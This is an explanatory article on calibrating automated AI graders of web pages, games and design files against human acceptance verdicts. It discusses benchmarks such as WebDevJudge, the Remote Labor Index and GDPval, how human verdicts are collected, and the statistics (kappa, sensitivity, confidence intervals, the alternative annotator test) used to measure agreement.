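# Calibrating automated graders against human acceptance for visual and interactive outputs

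## What an automated grader of visual work does

An automated grader is a model, or an agent built on one, that scores or accepts another AI system's output in place of a person. Developers use these graders because AI systems now produce far more web applications, images, videos, slides, drawings and 3D models than people can check. Many graders of such work use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Calibrating a grader means adjusting and checking it until its verdicts and its acceptance rate (the share of outputs it accepts) match those of qualified people.

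### From a request to a score

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models grade web pages, gives the example request "build a book review page". A coding model answers with a folder of source code, which is the deliverable, the file or set of files handed in for the task. A grader has to render the page, observe it, judge what it has observed and turn the judgment into a score, and it can lose information at every step.

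Rendering turns code or a file into what a person would see on screen. It needs an environment to run in, and code that works on one machine may fail on another. Li and colleagues deployed every page in one standard setup with the most common software packages, and deployment failures still eliminated 747 of the 2,460 pairs of pages that had passed their earlier filters. In some failures the server returned a blank page with no error code, so the problem was visible only in a screenshot. Benchmark builders can drop such cases, but a grader in daily use has to determine whether a blank page means broken work or a missing package in its own setup.

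The grader then observes the page, either by reading the source code, looking at screenshots, watching a recording, or opening the page and using it. The opening screenshot of a book review page may show a form, some stars and a "Submit" button, but not whether the button saves anything. The code contains the instruction to save, but a grader reading it can easily miss that a long title runs over the button. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' preference between two pages 60.6% of the time from opening screenshots alone, 69.6% from code alone and 70.3% from both. The screenshots may have added so little to the code because they show only the first view of a page that people are supposed to click through.

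A grader that operates an application can check much of what a screenshot misses, as long as its agent can perform the necessary actions. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), an agent clicks and types its way through web applications and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO to each test. *EvoWeb* leaves hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation out of its tests because the agent could not handle them. The exclusions drew on engineers' inspection of about 200 test runs, which compared the agent's actions, the visual evidence and the scores with what each test was meant to check. Such a grader would not assess, for example, whether readers can drag titles into order on a book review page.

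Many graders judge work against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often yes-or-no checks. A language model wrote the rubrics for *WebDevJudge*. Each request has about 30 checks, which cover the page's purpose, visible elements and behavior. For a book review page, a check on visible elements might be "A field to input the book's rating", and a check on behavior might be "User can type text into the review text area".

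Graders make different errors on such checks depending on how they observe the work. Li and colleagues assembled 502 checks with known answers. GPT-4.1, reading only code, passed 90.0% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed did not work. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates the page, passed only 70.3% of the working features, and about 18% of the features it passed were broken. Both were right on 75.1% of the checks, so accuracy alone does not show that GPT-4.1 passed more broken features and UI-TARS-1.5 rejected more working ones. Code can look correct and still fail when it runs, while an agent that fails to operate a working control will report it as broken.

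Graders can also be too literal. One rubric called for a row of rating stars labeled "Demonstration", and the page labeled the row "Presentation". A person accepted it, but a language model and an agent both rejected it, even though their instructions told them to accept equivalent features. Some graders also barely use the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) replaced the image that a question was about with a plain black one. On average, GPT-5.1's scores for the answers fell by only 19% of the distance to the bottom of the scale, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 91%.

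The scoring rule determines how much each strength or flaw counts. One *WebDevJudge* scheme adds up 13 ratings from 1 to 5, and a page wins if it leads by two points on the resulting scale of 13 to 65. Another weights the rubric's checks of purpose, visible elements and behavior at 1, 3 and 2. Under those weights, a book review page whose form and buttons do nothing still gets two thirds of the maximum score if it passes every check of purpose and visible elements. Nukrai and colleagues give half a point for PARTIAL. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser games, gives no credit for a compound requirement unless every part of it holds, and gives zero on all requirements to any game that its grader judges will not run.

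### Why this is harder than grading text

A grader of written answers reads the same words the person will read, but with visual work, the file is different from what the person experiences, and a defect may exist in only one of them.

Overlapping text is visible only after the page is rendered, and other defects show up only when someone clicks. Among the features that failed in the 502 *WebDevJudge* checks, 30.9% failed because an element was missing, which a careful look at the page can reveal. Another 35.9% failed because the element was there but did not work, and a screenshot taken before any interaction can't distinguish these elements from working ones.

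The hardest defects to catch may be those that appear only in the native file, the file in the format of the program that made it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an example in which a client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. Because the picture doesn't show these defects, a grader has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and many agents still cannot operate that kind of software reliably.

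### Comparing two outputs or grading one

A grader can work in two formats. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or marks a tie. In single-output grading, it receives one output and assigns a score or a pass/fail label.

Both formats go back to the grading of chat answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so an overall agreement figure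 depends on the choice of pairs as well as the grader. Zheng and colleagues noted that each format has a drawback, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores miss small differences and may shift when the grading model changes.

A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of eleven vision-language models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, using 4,414 image-instruction pairs. GPT-4V, the best of them, picked the same winner as people in 77.3% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63.6% when they were included. Its scores on a 1-to-5 scale matched human scores much less closely, with a correlation of 0.490. Gemini's correlation was 0.304, mainly because it gave nearly everything about a 4. These numbers are not useful evidence about a grader built today, because the models in both studies are long superseded and the 2024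 material consisted of written responses to images, such as captions and answers about charts, rather than web pages or 3D files.

The gap between comparing and scoring did carry over to web pages, at least with the 2025 models in *WebDevJudge*, where pairwise comparison raised agreement with experts by more than eight percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on 70.3% of cases when it compared pages side by side and on 60.9% when it rated each page alone from 1 to 5. Part of the gap came from the rating scale, since replacing the ratings with yes-or-no checks raised agreement from 60.9% to 65.0%. A model can detect whether a page has a search box even if it can't consistently distinguish a 3 from a 4.

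### What the grader is supposed to match

People's opinion of an output can take several forms, and a grader that reproduces one of them may miss another.

A preference shows which of two outputs is better, but not whether either is good. In the public votes from which *WebDevJudge* draws its pages, voters can choose a tie in which both pages are bad.

A rubric score measures how many of the listed criteria an output meets. In *Cookie-Bench* (2026), for instance, human annotators answer only yes or no to 16 items about a web page, and scores for functionality and aesthetics are calculated from their answers. This simplifies the annotators' task and shows where a page falls short. But the score covers only the listed criteria, and strengths on some can offset failures on others.

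Human acceptance is a qualified person's judgment that whoever requested the output would take it as finished work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, uses this standard. A book review page could beat its rival and pass 28 of 30 checks but still be rejected if the two failed checks are saving a review and displaying it later. A page can also fail a rubric check and be accepted, because the client may be content without something the rubric's writer thought of.

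Whether a grader should predict preferences, rubric scores or acceptance depends on the decision it supports. A preference is enough to pick the better of two drafts. If work will go to a client without human review, the grader needs to predict acceptance, and good results on preferences or rubric scores are only indirect evidence that it can.

### Three different claims about accuracy

"The grader agrees with people" can mean that it ranks systems in the same order as people do, gives the same verdict on each item, or accepts the same share of outputs. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often cited in support of another.

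*OCTAVE* provides a case in which they separate cleanly. GPT-6 Astra graded browser games from their source code, with no screenshots and no play. People played a sample of the same games and said whether each requirement was satisfied. The two sets of verdicts overlap on 241 requirements:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 102 | 81 |
| People: not satisfied | 11 | 47 |

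The grader ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical orders). It did poorly on individual requirements, matching people's verdicts on 149 of 241, or 61.8%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.26 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The grader also passed far fewer requirements than people did, 46.9% compared with 75.9%.

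The ranking stayed the same because the grader was too strict with every system, though not equally so. The shortfall ranges from 11 percentage points for Fable 5 to 41 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so adding the average shortfall of 29 points to every system's score would leave some scores badly wrong. These per-system figures are noisy because each system had only 22 to 34 requirements and a single person assessed each game. Li and colleagues rightly treat the pooled table as their main evidence. Graders can also be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one that ranked models well but overstated the acceptance rate of newer models two- to threefold.

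A grader can also get the averages right but many of the individual items wrong. In *UI2App* (2026), GPT-6 Luna graded interactions in generated web applications from code and screenshots, while people labeled what the running applications did. The grader ranked six models in the same order as people did, and its average score for a model was off by only 1.57 points. Yet it disagreed with people on 18.2% of the individual interaction outcomes, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel when averaged over a model's applications. The models were also fairly easy to rank, since people's scores for them ranged from about 3 to 36. The grader is good enough to choose a model from that group, but a developer using it to check one particular application would get the wrong answer on nearly one interaction in five.

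## Collecting the human verdicts

Every comparison between a grader and people treats the people's verdicts as the right answer. Those verdicts depend on who judges, what question they answer, what they can open and operate, how many people judge each item, and how the organizers settle ties and disputes. The three projects compared here made quite different choices.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, animations and web games, and had people decide whether a client would accept the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had experts compare AI work with a human professional's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. *WebDevJudge* (Li and colleagues) had experts re-judge pairs of web pages that members of the public had already voted on.

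| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | WebDevJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Trained workers and subject experts | Experts in the task's occupation | Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds |
| Question | Would a reasonable client accept this? | Which deliverable is better? | Which page is better, or do they tie? |
| Compared with | A professional's work, marked as the reference | A professional's work, unmarked | Another model's page |
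| Rubric | No | No | Yes, written by a language model |
| Agreement between judges | 94.4% | 71% | 89.7% |

The agreement rates are for different questions, so the protocol with the highest rate isn't necessarily the best. The Remote Labor Index rate, for instance, is high partly because evaluators rejected nearly everything.

### Who judges

The client is the natural judge because they know what they wanted and have to use the result, but few clients will review the same floor plan from ten models. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked evaluators to judge as a "reasonable client" would and to set aside their own preferences. This makes verdicts more consistent, but it misses anything the actual client cared about and left out of the brief.

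A stand-in also needs expertise in the kind of work being judged. One Remote Labor Index project involves making a new version of a client's engagement ring. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer examination the Center for AI Safety found it unprofessional because of its crude rounded prongs. Someone who has never made jewelry could easily miss that flaw and accept the ring.

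OpenAI's graders worked in the occupation each task came from. The professionals it recruited to write the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The expertise of the Remote Labor Index evaluators is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues describe a mix of trained workers and subject experts, while Scale AI, which runs the evaluations, calls them all "trained experts" on its leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

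Members of the public are cheaper and more numerous than experts. *WebDevJudge* uses votes from WebDev Arena, a public site where a visitor types a request, gets a page from each of two models and picks a winner. These voters are closer to a client than any expert in one respect, because they wrote the request themselves. But they had little at stake and could vote after a glance.

### Which question they answer

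Remote Labor Index evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose one of three verdicts. They give the lowest if the AI's work falls short of the professional's and a reasonable client would not accept it. They give the middle verdict if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does and the client would accept it, and the highest if it is also better overall. The benchmark's main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects that receive either of the top two verdicts.

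This scale uses a single verdict to record both whether the work is as good as the professional's and whether a client would accept it. The two answers usually agree, but suppose an AI's logo is a little weaker than the professional's and the client would still be happy to use it. The lowest verdict is wrong because the client would accept the logo, and the middle one is wrong because the logo isn't as good. Evaluators have to choose which half of the wording to ignore, and they may choose differently. Anyone collecting verdicts for a grader that will predict acceptance should ask about acceptance by itself and record the comparison separately.

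*GDPval* has its graders rank deliverables, not decide whether they would accept each one. The graders often consider structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's, but a client might still have accepted some of the rest.

The choice of question also affects how often judges agree. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables, saying which was closer to completing the project and which had higher quality. Completion decided the winner unless both deliverables were complete, in which case quality did. With ties as a third possible result, evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

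Both projects also required written reasons, which are useful for building a grader later. In about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or incomplete parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A grader that reads only a document's text would miss many of those formatting errors.

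### What they see and can operate

Evaluators need to be able to open the work they judge, so for the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues built a web platform that displays dozens of file formats, including 3D models and layered design files, in the same way for everyone. They left out projects whose formats the platform could not easily display, and they told the AI agents which formats to use. This makes the verdicts more consistent but limits them to work that the platform can display. A client who opens the same file in other software may run into problems that no evaluator saw.

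Evaluators also need the native files, or they would miss defects like the malformed 3D model behind GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom render.

Time also limits what evaluators see. Remote Labor Index evaluators had at most 20 minutes per acceptance verdict and used 11.4 on average, for projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. That is enough time to notice that a video runs 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client wanted, a failure Mazeika and colleagues describe, but it may be too little to discover that a game breaks on its third level. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer reviews. The Center for AI Safety reports that AI work has since improved, with the best automation rate rising from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% less than a year later.

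Teams also choose whether judges know who made each output. OpenAI removed labels and took model names out of filenames, but some clues remained. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Remote Labor Index evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's because the scale's wording refers to it. That could make them harsher or more lenient toward the AI's work. A team could measure the effect by hiding the labels on a random half of its items.

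### How many people judge each item

Three independent evaluators judge each Remote Labor Index deliverable, and the majority decides. This reduces the effect of individual errors but does not remove it. For example, if 3% of deliverables deserved acceptance and each evaluator got 10% of verdicts wrong at random, a single evaluator would report an acceptance rate of about 12%, because most of the accepted deliverables would be bad ones accepted by mistake. A majority of three would be wrong on only 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but it would still report 5.6%, nearly double the true rate.

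Mazeika and colleagues therefore audit every AI deliverable that evaluators mark as successful. The audit removes false acceptances but leaves wrongful rejections in place. This hardly matters when almost no work deserves acceptance. As models improve, however, there will be more good work to reject by mistake, and auditing only accepted work will make the measured acceptance rate too low. More votes and audits also do little to correct errors that all evaluators share, such as misjudging a working file because the platform displays it badly.

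For a yes-or-no verdict, a third vote matters only when the first two differ. If pairs of evaluators agree on 94.4% of items, a team that calls in a third person only for disagreements needs that person for about one item in 18. The team gets the same majority verdicts as it would by collecting three votes on every item, with roughly a third fewer votes.

OpenAI's expert comparisons take far more time than Remote Labor Index verdicts. OpenAI took three outputs from each model for every task and had three people grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes around 2,000 hours of expert time. Three verdicts on every Remote Labor Index project take about 135 hours, at 11.4 minutes per verdict. Reviewers may well catch more when they spend longer, but neither study tested whether extra time changes the verdicts.

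The rule for handling ties needs to be set before judging starts. When three evaluators compare two AI deliverables and one prefers the first, one prefers the second and one calls a tie, Mazeika and colleagues record indifference. This is reasonable when the goal is to rank models, but if the verdicts will train or test a grader, it hides whether people found the pair equal or disagreed about it.

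### What a rubric changes

To test how far they could trust the public votes, Li and colleagues had two experts use 100 pairs of running pages and pick a winner from each pair without a rubric. They compared the experts' choices with each other and with the original votes. Then they wrote rubrics by hand for 50 pairs, and two annotators judged those pairs with the rubrics as a reference. A third annotator judged the same pairs with rubrics from a language model.

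| Verdicts compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Expert and original voter, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators, human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Human-written and model-written rubric | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The rubric seems to raise agreement between experts from 65% to 92% when ties are included, but only from 91.3% to 95.5% when they are excluded. The experts already usually agreed on the winner when they both picked one, and the rubric mainly helped them agree on when to call a tie. Part of the gain may also come from differences in the pairs, since the 50 judged with rubrics were a separate, smaller sample.

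Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement without a rubric to subjective bias in raw preferences, which a structured protocol can reduce. This is plausible, because one person may vote for a page for its colors while another notices that its buttons do nothing. Both would try the buttons if they were following a checklist.

High agreement shows that annotators can apply the rubric consistently, but not that the rubric has the right criteria. Two people who follow the same list will tend to agree even if it omits what the requester cared about. For example, if a visitor wanted a playful page and the rubric covers only features, both annotators may prefer the page the visitor liked less.

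With ties excluded, the experts picked a different winner than the voter on 22.6% of pairs, but disagreed with each other on only 8.7%. This gap could come from careless voting or from a real difference in taste. Careless voting could explain it if about a third of voters had chosen at random and the rest had agreed with experts as often as experts agree with each other. Showing voters the same pair again a week later would help distinguish the two explanations, since careless voters would often contradict themselves and people with a stable preference would not. Comparing the rubric-guided verdicts with the original votes would also help, because if the rubric removes noise, those verdicts should match the votes more often than the experts' unguided verdicts did. The published agreement rates do not include that comparison.

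A language model wrote the rubrics for most of the dataset, so the human verdicts partly reflect the model's criteria for a good page. An automated grader built on a similar model may apply similar criteria and so look more accurate on these labels than it is. The 90% match between human-written and model-written rubrics is some reassurance, although the model was given examples before writing its rubrics.

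A rubric works well for checking whether a page does what the request says. But experts with a checklist cannot replace the requester's unguided vote as evidence about taste, or about whether the requester would use the page.

### When a good rubric score is still a rejection

The research organization Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including research, graphic design and interactive data tools. Each model got about the same context as a new employee, one attempt and no human help. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

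In one graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style but produced a graph too crowded to communicate well. The graph could earn credit for correct data and labels even though a designer would have to redo it. Hong and colleagues also note that the items models meet may be the easier ones, so meeting 65% of all items doesn't necessarily mean doing 65% of the work.

The finding rests on a small sample of eleven tasks from one organization, and several are research tasks with little visual content. Epoch had also removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so "every task" excludes the clearest success. Hong and colleagues do not say in their summary who applied the rubric or how many people judged each task, which makes the 65% hard to compare with figures from other projects. Newer models did not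 change the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch treats a score of 100% as the point where it can hand a task over. For design work, even a perfect score may not be enough. In early trials for the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues wrote detailed rubrics for each project and found that a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, such as a web game that works but has amateurish graphics. An item such as "graphics look professional" would cover this, but graders would still have to make an overall judgment to score it. Mazeika and colleagues dropped the rubrics and had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole.

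### A specification

A team that wants to calibrate a grader to predict human acceptance could collect its verdicts as follows:

1. Recruit people who do this kind of work for a living, and try them out on deliverables with known defects. Where real clients are available, get their verdicts on some of the same items.
2. Give each judge the brief, the input files and every delivered file in its native format, with software that opens it. Have them use applications and games, and play videos to the end.
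3. Remove model names, and mix in work by human professionals without marking it.
4. Ask one yes-or-no question first: "Would the person who requested this take it as finished work?" Collect rubric checks and comparisons with other work only after that answer.
5. Require a sentence or two of reasons that name the deciding defect and the file or screen where it appears.
6. Have two people judge independently and add a third when they differ. Keep every vote, so that later tests can separate clear cases from disputed ones.
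7. Have a senior professional re-judge a random sample of both accepted and rejected work, without seeing the earlier verdicts.
8. Set the time limit from a pilot in which some judges have no limit, and lengthen it if they find defects that the others miss.

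## Measuring how well a grader matches people

Suppose people judge 240 deliverables and accept 20 of them. An automated grader judges the same 240 and accepts 45, including 15 of the 20 that people accepted. These invented counts fill four cells:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | a = 15 | c = 5 | 20 |
| People reject | b = 30 | d = 190 | 220 |
| Total | 45 | 195 | n = 240 |

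The common measures combine the cells in different ways. The last column below gives their values for a useless grader that rejects everything.

| Measure | Formula | This grader | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (a + d) / n | 85.4% | 91.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | 75.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 86.4% | 100% |
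| Acceptance-rate error | (b − c) / n | +10.4 points | −8.3 points |

The useless grader has the higher agreement rate because 220 of the 240 deliverables are bad, and it gets all of those right. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected if two graders kept their acceptance rates but chose deliverables at random. Here, both would accept a deliverable 20/240 × 45/240 = 1.6% of the time and both would reject it 220/240 × 195/240 = 74.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 76.0%, and kappa is (0.854 − 0.760) / (1 − 0.760) = 0.39.

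Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted work that the grader also accepts, and specificity is the share of human-rejected work that it also rejects. Even with a specificity of 86.4%, this grader makes 30 false acceptances, because there is so much bad work. People would accept only a third of the work it accepts, which matters most to anyone planning to send accepted work straight to clients.

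The grader accepts 18.8% of deliverables and people accept 8.3%, so the grader's rate is 2.25 times the human rate. Even a matching rate would be weak evidence that the grader accepts the right deliverables. A grader that accepted 20 deliverables, the same number as people but none of the same ones, would have an acceptance-rate error of zero and would still agree with people on 83.3% of deliverables.

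Agreement and kappa also change with the mix of work, even when the grader does not. If this grader kept its sensitivity and specificity on a batch where half the work was acceptable, its agreement rate would fall to 80.7% while its kappa rose to 0.61. It would also understate the 50% acceptance rate as 44.3%. A report on a grader should therefore include the four counts, which also let a team correct the overstated rate.

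### Agreement when people reject nearly everything

The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed on 94.4% of acceptance verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues reached that figure by revising the instructions and auditing evaluators, with a target of at least 85% on a random subset of projects. In their account of the evaluation, they do not give a formula or say which agents' deliverables the figure covers and whether the middle and top verdicts count as the same answer.

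The 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because the agents' acceptance rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. Two raters who each accept 2.5% of items at random will agree 0.025² + 0.975² = 95.1% of the time, and at 0.8% they will agree 98.4% of the time.

The agreement rate doesn't show that the evaluators were guessing, either. The published acceptance rates come after a majority vote and an audit that removed false acceptances, so individual evaluators probably accepted more than 2.5% of deliverables. If each accepted 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be 0.41. If each accepted 2.5%, kappa would be −0.15. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often a second evaluator also accepted a deliverable that the first had accepted.

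### How precise the figures are

Sensitivity in the invented example depends on only 20 deliverables, so it is much less certain than specificity, which depends on 220. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on m items is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

This gives intervals of 53% to 89% for sensitivity and 81% to 90% for specificity. For the acceptance-rate error, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, which gives an interval of 5.8 to 15.1 points. The usual large-sample interval for kappa is about 0.24 to 0.55. A team would need about 70 accepted deliverables to estimate sensitivity to within ten points either way, and at this acceptance rate it would have to judge around 860 deliverables to get that many.

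These formulas assume that the items are independent. If ten models attempt the same floor plan, a grader that misreads the brief may get all ten wrong, and the intervals will be too narrow. A bootstrap over tasks corrects for this. It draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps every deliverable for each drawn task, recalculates the measure, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues instead resampled the grades each deliverable had received, so their intervals reflect variation in grading but not in the selection of tasks.

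Rare acceptances also make it hard to check for wrongful rejections. Two of the Remote Labor Index researchers re-judged a random deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5.8% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). But this limit applies to the share of rejected deliverables that deserved acceptance, and evaluators rejected most deliverables. The check cannot rule out, for example, that evaluators accepted 2.5% of the work and 5.8% of the rest was also good enough, in which case they missed more than two thirds of the acceptable work. A better check would oversample near misses, such as deliverables that one of the three evaluators had accepted.

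### Ranking systems and judging single items

The graders in *OCTAVE* and *UI2App* ranked systems well but misjudged many single items. The gap between ranking accuracy and single-item accuracy can be even wider. In a second invented example, each of five systems produces 100 outputs, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 70%.

| System | People accept | Grader accepts | Both accept | Same verdict |
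|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 34 | 7 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 38 | 14 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 42 | 21 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 46 | 28 | 70 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 35 | 70 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)), where k is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Both columns of acceptances put the systems in the same order, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. Yet the grader is wrong on 30% of items for every system, and a grader that rejected everything would also get 350 of the 500 verdicts right. The original grader's acceptance rate equals the human rate for system E but is 3.4 times the human rate for system A.

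The grader can still rank systems correctly when some of its verdicts are wrong, because a better system produces more good outputs for it to accept. Judging more outputs per system would make the ranking more reliable but would not make individual verdicts more accurate.

A correlation over only a few systems is also very uncertain. Five systems have 120 possible orders. One gives a correlation of 1 and four give 0.9, so a grader that ranked at random would reach at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. With three systems, it would get the order right one time in six. For five systems, a correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95% interval from near zero to 0.99. For eight systems, as in *OCTAVE*, a correlation of 0.95 has an interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.99.

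Beating random order is a weak test of a grader. If the set mixes old and new models, ordering them by release date might do almost as well. A harder test would be to take pairs of models with similar human acceptance rates and count how often the grader ranks the one people accept more often first.

### How ties change agreement

In pairwise comparison, how ties are counted can change an agreement rate by more than 30 points. When Remote Labor Index evaluators compared two AI deliverables, they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

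Agreement is 56.9% if only identical verdicts count, and 56.9 + 37.2/2 = 75.5% if a tie against a winner earns half credit. If all comparisons with a tie are excluded, agreement could be as high as 56.9 / (56.9 + 5.9) = 90.6%, though it would be lower if some of the identical verdicts were ties.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues) scores a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0. It defines agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores, so a tie gets half credit when compared with either preference. By this measure, OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was likely to grade badly.

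Half credit raises the score of a grader with no skill. A grader that always calls a tie scores at least 50%, and one that picks randomly among the three verdicts averages 50% on items where people choose a winner and 67% on items where they call a tie. A five-point gap between the grader and the experts is larger than it looks because the useful part of the scale starts at 50% or higher. Both agreement figures were highest for the weakest models, whose deliverables are easier to distinguish from a professional's and rarely win.

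### Human agreement as a reference point

An agreement rate of 70% could be poor for checking whether a button works and excellent for judging a logo. The rate at which people agree with each other on the same task is a rough guide to what a grader can achieve. A grader far below that rate has clear room to improve, but a grader could also exceed it, because both people in a pair make mistakes.

A grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose each person gives the correct yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, while a perfect grader agrees with either of them on 90%. So the fact that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81%, does not imply a measurement error.

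Comparing a grader with the wrong human figure can easily make it look better than it is. In the example, a grader that is right 85% of the time is worse than every person. It agrees with a single person 78% of the time, while two people agree with each other 82% of the time. But a majority of three people is right 97.2% of the time, and the grader agrees with that majority on 83% of items. If a developer compares this 83% with the 82% agreement between two people, the grader appears to meet the human standard. The 83% should instead be compared with how often one person agrees with a majority of *other* people.

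Errors that people share can lower the score of an accurate grader. If every evaluator misses the same defect in a 3D model, they will agree with each other, and a grader that flags the defect will lose points for it. Measures based only on human verdicts cannot detect these shared errors.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the fair comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can take a person's place. At least three people judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model judges them too. The procedure is then:

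1. Set one person aside. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the model, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person set aside.
2. Give the model a win on the item if its share is at least as high as the person's. Give the person a win by the same rule, so that both win when the shares are equal.
3. Calculate the model's win rate and the person's win rate over all items. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε.
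4. Repeat for each person, and adjust the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on each other.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, if the model and two people accept a web page but a third person rejects it, the model ties with each of the first two people and beats the third.

The margin ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of ε largely decides the result. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Because experts cost the most, a model that replaces them is allowed the largest shortfall. That may suit a research team labeling data, but it is a poor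 default where a false acceptance would send broken work to a client.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are long out of date, but one result on images is still useful. Every model that could read images passed the test for describing the color of skin lesions but struggled with their shape, including asymmetry and irregular borders. A single result for the whole rubric could hide this difference, so each criterion needs its own test.

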